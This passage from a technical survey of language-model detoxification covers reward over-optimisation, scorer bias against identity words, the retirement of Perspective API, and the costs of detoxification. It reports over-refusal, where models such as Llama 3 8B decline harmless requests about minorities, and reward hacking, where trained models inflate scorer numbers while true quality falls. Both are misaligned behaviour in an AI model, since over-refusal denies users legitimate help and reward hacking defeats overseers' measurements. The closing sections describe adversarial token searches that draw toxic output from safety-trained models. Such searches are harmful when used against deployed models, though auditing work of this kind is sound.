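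For best-of-n, the slope of R is α − 2βd, so quality peaks at d = α/(2β), where R = α²/(4β). With α = 1 and β = 0.25, R peaks at 1 when d = 2, a divergence of 4 nats. By the earlier best-of-n formula, ln n − (n − 1)/n, this corresponds to about 147 completions. The table assumes that the score assigned by the scorer grows in proportion to d, which is roughly what Gao and colleagues saw.

| Completions (n) | d | Scorer's number | Gold score |
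|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 1.63 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 2.40 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 2.92 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 3.80 | 0.66 |

Going from 147 to 60,000 completions raises the score by more than half but lowers quality by a third. Although the values of α and β are invented, the shape of the curve is well supported. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 completions, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

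For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1). Reinforcement learning moved much further from the original model than best-of-n did for the same gain, so a divergence that is safe for one method may be too large or needlessly small for the other.

Random noise in the score explains only part of this. If quality and noise are independent and normally distributed, the share of any rise in the score that comes from better quality is Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)). When the noise has a third of the variance of quality, three-quarters of the rise is real. Such noise makes progress slower than it looks but never reverses it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to texts unlike the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in that data, the reward model will keep scoring longer answers higher long after extra length has stopped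 helping. A toxicity scorer trained on forum comments could fail in the same way on kinds of abuse that commenters rarely wrote.

A KL penalty doesn't solve this problem. In these experiments, the gold score depended only on how far the model had moved from its starting point, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It can keep the model from passing the peak but can't raise the peak, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings. To find the peak, a developer needs a separate check of the model's text, ideally by people, because the scorer's number rises throughout training.

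Retraining the scorer on the model's latest output should help more. Gao and colleagues calculate, under simplifying assumptions, that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds βd log k to the final gold score. With β = 0.25, d = 3 and four rounds, the gain would be about 1. They did not test this prediction.

These experiments covered general instructions, not toxicity, and the gold model only approximates human judgement. The same rise and fall probably occurs with toxicity scorers, but we can't assume the peak would be in the same place.

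### Whether better scorers solve the problem

Larger reward models are more reliable under optimisation. In Gao and colleagues' tests, quality reached a higher peak with larger reward models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that training with a 7-billion-parameter reward model tended to raise the score by making answers longer, whereas answer lengths were much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one.

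The effect of the trained model's size is less clear. Gao and colleagues compared two sizes and found about the same amount of over-optimisation in both. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites experiments in which more capable agents often got higher scores than weaker ones but did worse at the real task.

Accuracy on a fixed test is a poor guide to how well a scorer will work as a reward. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge which of two stories was better, then used these judges to train other models to write. A larger judge, with 32 billion parameters and trained on Reddit votes, graded their writing. Judges that reasoned before answering agreed with the larger judge more often on existing stories, but judges that answered immediately trained the better writer in seven of eight comparisons. One judge worked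 better as a reward at 79.2% accuracy than after further training had raised its accuracy to 82.3%.

The larger judge also answers immediately, which may have favoured other judges that do. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, the writers trained by the immediate-answer judges won only 42. In one setting, 94% of the top-rated writer's stories began with the same line, so high grades didn't guarantee good writing. Still, the results are a good reason not to choose a toxicity reward only by its accuracy on rated comments, which is the main evidence for Faal and colleagues' six-task reward model.

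More training data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, repeated the best-of-n experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the gain in true quality is at most

σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

where σ is the spread of true quality among responses, K the KL divergence, M the number of comparisons and p the share of all responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't raise this limit, and only more data can.

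In the experiments, the peak grew roughly in proportion to √(log M). If it were exactly proportional, 500 times as much data would raise the peak by 40%, and doubling the largest dataset would raise it by less than 3%. The exact formula is uncertain, because log M fitted almost as well for the smallest reward model. Under either formula, a developer can't expect to fix a scorer just by collecting more ratings of the same kind.

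### Why averaging several scorers helps only a little

If scorers make different mistakes, the others may correctly score a text that one of them gets wrong. In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) prove that training on the average of enough reward models approaches the result of training on true quality, provided the models' errors are unbiased. Averaging does not remove errors that all the models share.

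Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, express this as an effective number of judges. If J judges have errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, together they are worth

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent judges. In one test, four judges were worth about 1.5, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.56. At that correlation, no number of judges would be worth more than 1.8.

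Measuring how much judges disagree can't reveal an error they all share. If every judge overrates a text by 0.3, the scores are the same as if the text were 0.3 better and every judge were right. Afrin and Shihab prove that only outside evidence, such as a human rating, can distinguish the two cases.

In the main experiment, a small model generated 32 answers to each maths problem and the judges chose one. Averaging five judges' scores clearly reduced score inflation, but raised the share of correct choices by only about three percentage points over a typical single judge. With averaging, the chosen answer was correct for 10% of the problems, although more than a third of them had a correct answer among the 32. None of the more elaborate ways to combine the scores was clearly more accurate than the plain average.

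Training on the average of several models' judgements can also fail. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) used the average judgement of four different models as the reward. This reward rose more smoothly than a single model's judgement, but accuracy on maths problems still fell after an initial improvement.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends both limiting how far the model drifts and improving the reward. That seems sensible for toxicity, where scorers are likely to share errors because so many learned from comments rated under Jigsaw's guidelines.

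### Identity words and toxicity scores

One well-documented shared error is treating a group's name as a sign of abuse. According to *Bye Bye Perspective API*, Dixon and colleagues found in Jigsaw's own early tests in 2018 that harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man" scored as toxic. Words such as "Muslim" cause the same problem because they appear often in abusive comments and too rarely in friendly or neutral ones, so a scorer learns to associate them with abuse.

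Suppose 8% of training comments are toxic, and a group's name appears in 3% of the toxic comments and 0.5% of the others. By Bayes' rule, a comment containing the name has a 34% chance of being toxic (0.0024 / 0.0070). The figure is right for that collection of comments, but a scorer that relies on it will rate "I am a gay man" as far too toxic.

Optimisation can amplify a moderate scoring error until the model rarely mentions a subject. Suppose the reward is one minus the toxicity score, and a harmless sentence scores 0.5 with an identity word and 0.1 without it. With a KL penalty of weight 0.1, the optimal model's odds of producing the first sentence rather than the second are e⁴, or about 55, times lower than the original model's. The model would learn to avoid the subject, as Faal and colleagues feared, and its toxicity score would improve.

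Scorers also miss toxic text. *Bye Bye Perspective API* cites research showing that Perspective API misses much of the hate directed at marginalised groups, especially when recognising it requires background knowledge. An abusive Hindi word scored 0.10, while the same insult in English scored 0.97. A model detoxified using such scores could therefore still produce this abuse while avoiding harmless sentences about the people it targets.

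### Scoring every possible one-word answer

General reward models, like the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, have a similar bias. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) examined ten open reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. They had each model score every token in its vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens in models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 in those based on Gemma 2. Scoring every token makes a search algorithm unnecessary for one-token answers.

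One model gave its highest scores to words such as "love", and another to words such as "freedom". The first gave its lowest scores mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the second mostly to fragments of computer code. But the second model also gave "homosexuals" its second-lowest score, and the first put "blacks" among its lowest. Christian and colleagues suspect that the rejected answers in the training data mention such groups unusually often, much as abusive comments do in the data for toxicity scorers.

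A group's name may score low simply because it would be an odd answer to the question, so a comparison with human rankings is more informative about bias than the score alone. On the website EloEverything, more than 12,000 people had made 1.8 million choices between pairs drawn from roughly 7,500 things, people and concepts. "Black people" came about 203rd in the human ranking and 6,591st in the average ranking of the reward models. The volunteers don't represent the general public, and they saw pictures as well as words, but these differences can't easily explain a gap of more than 6,000 places.

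Christian and colleagues measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. It averaged 0.29 between people and reward models, and 0.55 between one reward model and another. Ignoring ties, a reward model put about 65% of pairs of items in the same order as people did, and about 78% in the same order as another reward model. Reward models evidently differ from people in some of the same ways, and averaging their scores can't remove these shared errors.

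The reward models' rankings differed most from people's at the bottom of the list. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most reward models ranked it considerably higher. This disagreement matters for detoxification, which depends on the scorer identifying the worst text.

Longer answers are too numerous to list, so Christian and colleagues searched for them with GCG. For one reward model, the lowest-scoring two-token answers the search found to both the "greatest thing" and "the worst thing ever" questions included the word "Jews". The word itself seems to lower the score, whatever the question. Many of the highest-scoring answers were ungrammatical, and one ended with "Cheers friend!" A developer can use such a search to find a reward model's mistakes before using it to train another model.

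### What reliance on Perspective API did

*Bye Bye Perspective API* reviews 241 papers that use or study Perspective API. Researchers used it to evaluate language models in 61 of them and to filter training text in 29. In Tech Brew's *How Google's forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023), a Jigsaw manager says that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had also used it to evaluate output and remove harmful training data.

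Jigsaw retrained the scorer over the years without giving researchers a way to keep using an older version. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts in 2023, about 10,000 prompts changed from toxic to non-toxic and 232 changed the other way, so the number of prompts rated toxic fell by 49%. Rescoring also changed the ranking of 37 language models in HELM, a widely used set of benchmarks. The same kind of change in the scorer made LTLA look clearly better than PPO.

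The service also had an undocumented limit: it read only the first 501 characters of a text. That is enough for the usual 20-token completion but not for a long one. Unless researchers split long texts before scoring them, the results for 1,000-token completions may reflect little beyond the opening.

Another problem arises when one scorer labels the training examples, filters the text and grades the finished model. Suppose it wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless sentences in a dialect. Filtering removes those sentences, so the model learns less of the dialect and writes it less often. The same scorer then flags less of the model's output, so the model's toxicity score improves.

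### What replaces Perspective API

Jigsaw is closing Perspective API, and after 31 December 2026 nobody will be able to use it to score new text or repeat an old measurement. Jigsaw says demand for a separate tool has fallen, and it won't help users move to another service. *Bye Bye Perspective API* provides Perspective's scores for 5.9 million existing texts from 77 datasets. Researchers can use these scores to compare new scorers with Perspective, but not to grade the output of a new model. To compare a new detoxification method with an old one, they will have to run both methods' outputs through the same new scorer.

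| Replacement | Who decides what counts as toxic | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Detoxify, an open classifier | Jigsaw, through the data from its public competitions | Scores swearing as toxic whatever the intent; covers 7 languages, compared with Perspective API's 18 |
| OpenAI's moderation service | OpenAI, through 13 fixed categories | OpenAI can change the model behind the same name |
| Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, open language models | Whoever writes the instructions | Results depend on the exact instructions |

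A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. Discourse, which makes forum software, says its customers already use language models for this, and that each community can adapt the judge to its own norms. This suits moderators better than a single definition for everyone, but it makes research harder to compare, because two studies can both report "toxicity" and measure different things.

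It is much less clear how closely these judges agree with people. *Bye Bye Perspective API* gives no agreement rate for language models on toxicity. Raychev and colleagues' largest judge agreed with Reddit votes on 79% of pairs of stories, where guessing would give 50%. Open insults are probably easier to judge than the quality of a story, but borderline comments may not be, since human raters were split on more than a fifth of the Civil Comments dataset.

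Judges can also disagree. Afrin and Shihab compared two judges from different model families and found a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems but −0.21 on open-ended prompts. Switching judges could therefore turn a good result into a bad one.

*Bye Bye Perspective API* recommends human labels where possible, and open models whose exact version researchers can cite. Anyone who uses a language model as the judge should also publish its settings and full instructions. Other researchers can then at least repeat the measurement, and they can use the human labels to judge how far to trust it.

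## What detoxification costs in usefulness

Detoxification can make a model less useful in four ways, and each needs its own measure.

| Cost | Usual measure |
|---|---|
| Less fluent text | Perplexity, or human ratings of grammar and sense |
| Worse coverage of some topics and dialects | Rise in perplexity on texts about or by particular groups |
| Loss of other abilities | Accuracy on standard tests before and after |
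| Over-refusal: declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones | Share of harmless requests that the model declines |

Many studies report only toxicity and perplexity. Saglam and Kalogerias, for example, compare methods by plotting one against the other. But perplexity can stay almost unchanged while the model becomes less useful in the other three ways.

### Why perplexity misses most of the costs

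Perplexity is an average over all the text in a test set, so it barely changes when a model gets much worse at rare kinds of text. Suppose a dialect makes up 0.1% of the test text and detoxification multiplies the model's perplexity on it by 100. The loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity, rises by 4.6 on the dialect but by only 0.0046 overall, so overall perplexity rises by less than half a per cent.

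Testing each group's texts separately helps, but it can still miss a model that avoids a subject. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, prove this for output filters. Suppose a filter accepts each text x with a probability c(x) that is never below ε, and the model tries again after each rejection. If Z is the average acceptance rate, the filtered model writes x with probability

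p′(x) = p(x) c(x) / Z ≥ ε p(x)

because c(x) is at least ε and Z is at most 1. For a text of n tokens, the loss per token can therefore rise by at most −(ln ε)/n. A filter that accepts every other text but only one in 100 texts about women makes that subject 100 times rarer relative to the rest. Yet for texts of 100 tokens, perplexity rises by at most 4.7%, even on the texts about women. The model decides only once whether to bring up a subject, and perplexity spreads that decision over every token.

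Two models with similar perplexity can also differ in ability. Welbl and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on strictly filtered text, and its loss was about the same as that of a 417-million-parameter model trained on unfiltered text. But the larger model scored only 34.9% on LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use information from much earlier in a passage, while the smaller model scored 41.9%.

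Over-refusal is even harder to detect using perplexity. "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that" is a fluent sentence, so a model that declined every request could still have low perplexity.

### What human raters said about the remaining toxic texts

Welbl and colleagues tested three ways to make their 1.4-billion-parameter model less toxic:

- **Filtered training text:** they trained new models without the documents that Perspective API scored above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% or 22% of the original documents.
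- **An output filter:** the model wrote up to four completions and returned the first that a separate classifier scored below 0.01, or the best of the four if none did.
- **PPLM**, one of the early steering methods.

The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 completions. "Filtered training" is the strictest version.

| Method | Toxic prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 87% | 44% |
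| PPLM | 76% | 25% |
| Filtered training | 41% | 17% |
| Output filter | 31% | 5% |
| Filtered training and output filter | 8% | 1% |
| All three | 8% | 1% |

At least three people then rated each of 300 texts per method, a sample chosen to include many texts with high automatic toxicity scores. Average toxicity according to the raters fell roughly in line with the automatic scores, which confirmed that the methods worked. But raters often disagreed with the scorer about texts that still scored above 0.75, and after strong detoxification they judged most of these texts non-toxic.

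After detoxification, most of the completions that a toxicity scorer still flags can be harmless. Suppose the scorer flags 60 of 1,000 completions, 50 of them toxic and 10 harmless. If detoxification removes 48 of the toxic completions and five of the harmless ones, seven flagged completions remain, and five of those are harmless. Reducing the score further would then mostly remove harmless text.

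Many of the texts wrongly flagged as toxic mentioned a minority. Among texts that scored above 0.5 for toxicity, the word "gay" appeared in 4% of those from the original model and 30% of those from the model with the strictest training filter. One of the researchers read 50 such texts and judged about a third harmless, a third toxic and a third unclear. There is less evidence for the strongest treatment, which combined all three methods, because only three of its texts in the rated sample scored 0.75 or more.

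The raters saw almost no loss of fluency. The share of texts they found comprehensible, grammatical and consistent with the prompt stayed within four percentage points of the original model's for every method. PPLM's result is slightly inflated because Welbl and colleagues removed its most repetitive texts before the rating.

### Text about and by minorities

The drop in coverage was easier to see. Before filtering, the model predicted Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the training text raised the loss more for actresses than for actors, and more for sentences about minority ethnic groups than for those about European Americans. The loss rose most for sentences about Hispanic Americans, which the original model had predicted best, so filtering introduced a new bias instead of only worsening an old one.

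Filtering also affected dialects unequally. Perspective API gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of a sample of tweets in African American English, compared with 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English, so a filter based on it removes a larger share of African American English. Even before filtering, that dialect made up only about 0.07% of the documents in the training text. The original model's perplexity was about twice as high on the African American English tweets as on the White-aligned ones, and filtering widened the gap.

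When Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, the scorer also gave higher toxicity scores to completions of those in African American English, both before and after detoxification. Human raters found no clear difference between the dialects, so at least part of the apparent difference came from the scorer.

Xu and colleagues measured how this gap changes with the strength of detoxification. They used pairs of tweets that express the same content in the two dialects, so differences in subject could not explain the gap. The unmodified GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on the African American versions as on the others. As they increased GeDi's steering strength, the ratio rose to almost 400.

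That figure exaggerates what a user would notice, because it measures how well the model predicts particular human tweets, not how its own text reads. GeDi's default setting was so strong that perplexity became nearly infinite, and Xu and colleagues had to use a hundredth of that setting for their main perplexity comparison. But crowdworkers also noticed the loss of quality in the completions, especially in how well they stayed on topic. When judging this, they preferred GeDi's text only half as often after African American prompts as after White-aligned ones.

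Both studies date from 2021 and used models that are tiny by current standards. Newer chat models show a related problem when they refuse to discuss some groups. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) tested 21 open models with up to 72 billion parameters in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*. Llama 3.1 8B refused 8.6% of harmless prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of machine-written statements about minorities, but 16.3% of those that mention Jewish people. Llama 3 8B refused to respond to a user who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish, saying that a reply might seem discriminatory.

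Protection against real abuse also varied by group and model. Airavata, an Indian model, produced harmful replies to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities, the highest rate for any group and model. Al Hasan and Biswas did not compare dialects, so their results don't show whether newer models still handle African American English worse.

### Refusing harmless requests

Suppose someone asks why a particular slur is offensive. A good answer explains the word's history and probably repeats it, so a toxicity scorer might give the answer 0.6 and a polite refusal 0.02. If the model is trained with a reward of one minus the toxicity score and a KL penalty of weight 0.1, its odds of refusing at the optimum are e^5.8, or about 330, times what they were before. A model that refused this question 1% of the time before training would refuse it 77% of the time afterwards. Its average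 toxicity score would fall, but most people who asked the question would not get an answer.

Tests for over-refusal use requests that only look dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer program. One widely used set, XSTest, has 250 safe prompts and 200 similar but unsafe ones, according to *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026). Without the unsafe prompts, a model that never refused anything would get a perfect score.

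Al Hasan and Biswas report both kinds of failure on OR-Bench, another such set. A selection of their results:

| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful replies to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Airavata 7B | 40.7% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3 8B | 11.1% | 0.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 9.5% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 7B | 0.3% | 29.7% |

Across all 21 models, the two rates were almost uncorrelated (r = −0.03). Qwen did better than Llama on both, so safety doesn't require frequent refusals. But the models were built by different companies in different ways, so a developer can't use this correlation to predict what will happen when they make one model stricter.

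Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) has better evidence on that point. Anthropic tested its models on harmful requests and on sensitive but harmless ones, in 16 policy areas and seven languages. It ran the tests first without added instructions, then with its consumer app's instructions, which include safety guidance.

| Model | Safe replies to harmful requests: no instructions | With instructions | Harmless requests refused: no instructions | With instructions |
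|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 0% | 0.34% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 0.09% | 0.47% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 0.59% | 1.54% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 0.01% | 0.59% |

For every model, the instructions made harmful replies rarer and refusals of harmless requests more common. There is therefore a trade-off within a single model, though all the refusal rates are low. Whether the instructions are worthwhile depends on how common harmful requests are. If a million sensitive requests include 1,000 harmful ones, Fable 5.1's instructions prevent about 49 harmful replies and cause about 3,400 needless refusals. That may be worthwhile if the replies would do serious harm, but probably not if they would only contain a rude word.

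Similarly, Anthropic reported in June that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in cyber-related coding tests much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused more harmless ones.

These rates describe the model alone, without the separate classifiers that Anthropic runs alongside it. According to the system card, these classifiers still block some harmless uses. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 handed about 8% of its benchmark tasks to an older model, mostly science questions. That share is far higher than the model's own refusal rate of 0.01%, and a weaker answer is a loss to the user whichever part of the system caused it. However, these safeguards target biology and cybersecurity rather than insults.

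Refusal rates also depend on what counts as a refusal. The raters in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026), a study of how the wording of safety-training examples affects false refusals, counted a reply as a refusal if it seemed helpful but withheld the main information, or if it lectured about risks without answering. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (2026) uses a judge prompt to detect direct refusals, with phrases such as "I'm not allowed to answer that question". A model that learns to be evasive instead of refusing outright would have a lower refusal rate by the second standard than by the first.

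That second study uses reward models to reduce over-refusal. On harmless prompts, the reward is the average of a general helpfulness score and GPT-5 mini's judgement of whether the reply is a refusal. Refusing to explain the slur would then lower the model's reward instead of raising it. The method depends on knowing which prompts are harmless, since applying the same reward to harmful prompts would train the model to comply with them.

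### Searching for harmless prompts that a model refuses

Fixed tests of over-refusal contain few harmless prompts that current models still refuse. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) pooled 5,914 harmless prompts from public over-refusal tests and gave them to six models. It describes the classic tests as "close to saturated", so they can no longer distinguish good models from slightly better ones. Finding the remaining false refusals requires a search, much as finding rare toxic completions does.

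The same study built a small set in this way. Language models, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, helped write requests from a template that people had designed. The researchers kept a request if Claude Opus 5 refused it in at least one of four attempts, and after removing duplicates they had 60 requests from 116 candidates. This method resembles Perez and colleagues' simplest attacker, which wrote many questions and kept the ones that worked. Four attempts will miss many requests that the model refuses only occasionally. If a model refuses a request one time in ten, the chance of seeing at least one refusal in four attempts is 34%.

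A more ambitious search could reuse the methods for finding toxic text. The auditing objective would score a pair highly if it combined a harmless prompt with a refusal, and an attacker model could learn from those scores. Gradient-guided search seems less suitable because it would probably return gibberish, and refusing gibberish doesn't make a model less useful.

The main difficulty in searching for false refusals is checking that the prompts are harmless. Suppose an attacker writes 5,000 harmful and 5,000 harmless prompts, and a classifier wrongly passes 5% of the harmful ones. If the target model refuses 99% of harmful prompts and 0.1% of harmless ones, the search returns about 248 correct refusals and only five false ones. If the model instead refused 10% of harmless prompts, the search would return 500 false refusals and the same 248 correct ones. The fewer harmless prompts a model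 refuses, the larger the share of results that are classifier mistakes. Starting from a template for harmless requests avoids much of this problem, but it limits the search to failures someone already suspected.

### Effects on general ability

Mild detoxification seems to reduce ability only slightly. In Welbl and colleagues' experiments, the original model scored 50.1% on LAMBADA. Removing the 15% of training documents with the highest toxicity scores reduced this to 48.5%, while the toxicity probability on harmless prompts fell from 44% to 28%. Removing 43% of the documents reduced the LAMBADA score to 43.9%, and the strictest filter lowered it to 15 points below the original. Some of this loss may come from training on less varied documents.

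Filtering also made it harder to detect toxicity from the model's internal values. A classifier trained on those values dropped from an F1 score of 0.78 to 0.73. F1 combines the share of toxic texts the classifier finds with the share of its flagged texts that are toxic. A model that is worse at recognising abuse is less useful to moderators and harder to steer using its own assessments of toxicity.

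Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, therefore added toxic text to the training data instead of filtering it out. They trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with about a billion parameters, on a fixed amount of clean web text plus enough text from 4chan, a forum known for abuse, to make up between 0% and 25% of the total. A moderate amount of 4chan text slightly improved scores on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, although these models were also trained on more text overall.

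Li and colleagues' explanation is that a model has more concepts than dimensions to store them in, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. The overlap between two directions of length 1 is their dot product. If the toxicity direction has a dot product of 0.8 with a harmless concept's direction, pushing the model 10 units away from toxicity also moves that concept by 8 units. With a dot product of 0.4, the same push moves the concept by 4 units. In a toy model, Li and colleagues found that a concept overlapped less with others when the training data contained more examples of it. In Olmo, classifiers applied to the model's internal values also detected toxicity slightly better when the training text included 4chan.

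They then steered the models away from toxicity by shifting internal values in 30 attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens. The table gives average toxicity, on a scale from 0 to 100, and the loss on ordinary web text.

| Training text | Treatment | Toxicity on ToxiGen | Toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | None | 41.4 | 31.2 | 2.60 |
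| Clean | Polite instruction | 32.1 | 31.0 | 2.62 |
| Clean | Weak steering | 36.3 | 24.8 | 2.63 |
| Clean | Medium steering | 28.3 | 20.4 | 2.72 |
| Clean | Strong steering | 19.8 | 13.3 | 2.88 |
| 10% 4chan | None | 49.5 | 46.1 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Polite instruction | 29.1 | 24.8 | 2.62 |
| 10% 4chan | Weak steering | 16.3 | 20.1 | 2.65 |
| 10% 4chan | Medium steering | 8.2 | 14.3 | 2.85 |
| 10% 4chan | Strong steering | 2.6 | 7.1 | 3.23 |

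An instruction or weak steering barely raises the loss, but strong steering raises perplexity by about 32% for the clean model and 84% for the one trained on 4chan.

The fairest comparison is between models with about the same loss, such as the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85) and the clean model with strong steering (2.88). Of these two, the 4chan model is far less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). The 4chan model's advantage is clearer with weak steering, when it is about as toxic on RealToxicityPrompts as the clean model with medium steering and has a lower loss.

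The benefit of adding 4chan text also depends on the training method. With DPO, adding 10% 4chan text reduced toxicity on RealToxicityPrompts from 29.7 to 13.0, but with ordinary fine-tuning on example answers, toxicity fell only from 28.0 to 25.8. Adding more than 10% made steering less effective again.

These results are a good argument against removing all toxic text by default, but weak support for adding 4chan text to a large model's training data. The best share of 4chan text could be different at a larger scale, and a model trained on it is considerably more toxic until someone detoxifies it. Li and colleagues also used loss to measure how much steering degraded the model, and loss wouldn't reveal over-refusal or worse handling of a dialect.

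### A worked trade-off

The next table describes a hypothetical chat model at three steering strengths. The numbers are invented, but each column changes in the direction the studies above suggest. The last column is accuracy multiplied by the share of harmless requests that the model doesn't refuse.

| Steering | Toxic replies per 1,000 | Perplexity, all text | Perplexity, minority dialect | Accuracy when it answers | Harmless requests refused | Correct answers per 1,000 harmless requests |
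|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 12.0 | 36 | 60% | 1% | 594 |
| Weak | 8 | 12.3 | 40 | 59% | 2% | 578 |
| Medium | 3 | 13.0 | 60 | 56% | 8% | 515 |
| Strong | 1 | 14.5 | 150 | 48% | 25% | 360 |

Strong steering removes 95% of toxic replies, but the model also gives 39% fewer correct answers, and its perplexity on the dialect more than quadruples. Someone who measured only toxicity would still recommend strong steering, and adding overall perplexity would hardly change that, since a 21% rise looks modest.

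Each further reduction in toxicity also loses many more correct answers than the one before. Weak steering removes 12 toxic replies per 1,000 and loses 16 correct answers. Going from weak to medium removes five more toxic replies and loses another 63 correct answers, and going from medium to strong removes two more and loses another 155. Weak steering would be best for most purposes, although a product for children might justify the medium setting.

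Scalena and colleagues' comparison of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning reports the share of toxic replies and how the models use the prompt, but not the quality of the replies, so it leaves open whether detoxification made the models less useful. In one of its examples of successful detoxification, the toxicity score fell from 0.88 to 0.32, but the model answered a racist insult by saying that the man responsible "is a fan of Stan Dickens", which makes no sense.

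## Whether detoxified models withstand a new search

If p(x) is the probability of a toxic completion after prompt x, a toxicity test on a fixed set of prompts measures the mean of p(x) over that set, while a search looks for the largest p(x) over all possible prompts. Detoxification can greatly lower the mean while hardly changing the maximum.

The formula for the fine-tuning optimum shows how a new search could still find toxic completions. With rewards of −1 and +1 and β = 1, fine-tuning divides the odds of a toxic completion by e², or about 7.4, whatever the prompt. As in the earlier example, a 30% chance of a toxic completion falls to 5.5%, but a 99.9% chance falls only to 99.3%. If a prompt has just two possible completions, one toxic and one clean, greedy decoding still returns the toxic one whenever the original model gave it a probability above about 88%. A smaller β leaves fewer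 such prompts. At β = 0.1, greedy decoding returns the toxic completion only if the original model made it more than about 485 million times as likely as the clean one. But real training stops short of the optimum, and it may work less well on prompts unlike those it used, which a search can explore.

### What a failed search proves

The obvious check is to run a search on the detoxified model. In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) ran ARCA and GBDA on GPT-2, on a LLaMA model that could chat but had no safety training, and on Vicuna, which had some. The search could change up to 30 tokens of the user's message and had to make the model output a toxic phrase of one to three tokens. The chat software then added a marker to open the model's turn, so the search did not control the tokens right before the output, which ARCA does control in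 its original task.

The table gives the success rates when the optimised tokens came before the user's question and when they came after it.

| Model | ARCA, before | ARCA, after | GBDA, before | GBDA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 67% | 84% | 12% | 16% |
| LLaMA | 2% | 61% | 1% | 10% |
| Vicuna | 6% | 8% | 0% | 1% |

The drop from 61% to 8% suggests that Vicuna's safety training is effective, but at least some of the failures are due more to the search than to the model. When the optimised tokens came before the question, ARCA also failed on LLaMA, which nobody had trained to avoid toxic text.

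Carlini and colleagues tested this on problems they knew had solutions. They took a piece of Wikipedia text, tried up to a million different short token sequences in front of it, and recorded which token GPT-2 wrote next. For example, "Obama" nearly always follows "Barack", but an opening bracket before the name can make the model close the bracket instead. They chose continuations with a probability of about one in a million and ran each optimiser to find a sequence that produced them. ARCA solved 11% of these problems and GBDA 3%. With ten times as many tokens, ARCA solved only 31%.

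If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that a harmful prompt exists, and the search would find an existing one 11% of the time, then by Bayes' rule a failed search lowers the 50% only to 47%. The test problems used harmless words and only GPT-2, so 11% isn't the right figure for every model. But a failed search is weak evidence of safety unless the same search has succeeded on comparable problems.

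Carlini and colleagues also attacked chat models that accept images. Pixels vary almost continuously, so an optimiser can follow the gradient directly, and the attack produced the toxic text every time. They conjectured that a better search over text would succeed too. Later optimisers confirmed this by finding prompts that made safety-trained chat models produce text they normally refuse to write.

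### Why the toxic text is still within reach

One possible explanation is that training leaves the parts of the model that produce toxic words in place and merely stops activating them. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, found this in a GPT-2 with 355 million parameters. Each layer of the model contains thousands of neurons, which read the model's current internal state x and add something to it. Neuron i has a key k_i, which determines when it is active, and a value v_i, which determines what it adds. Together the neurons of one layer add

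Σ_i σ(k_i · x) v_i

where σ is close to zero for negative inputs. If a value points towards the embeddings of swearwords, an active neuron makes swearwords more likely.

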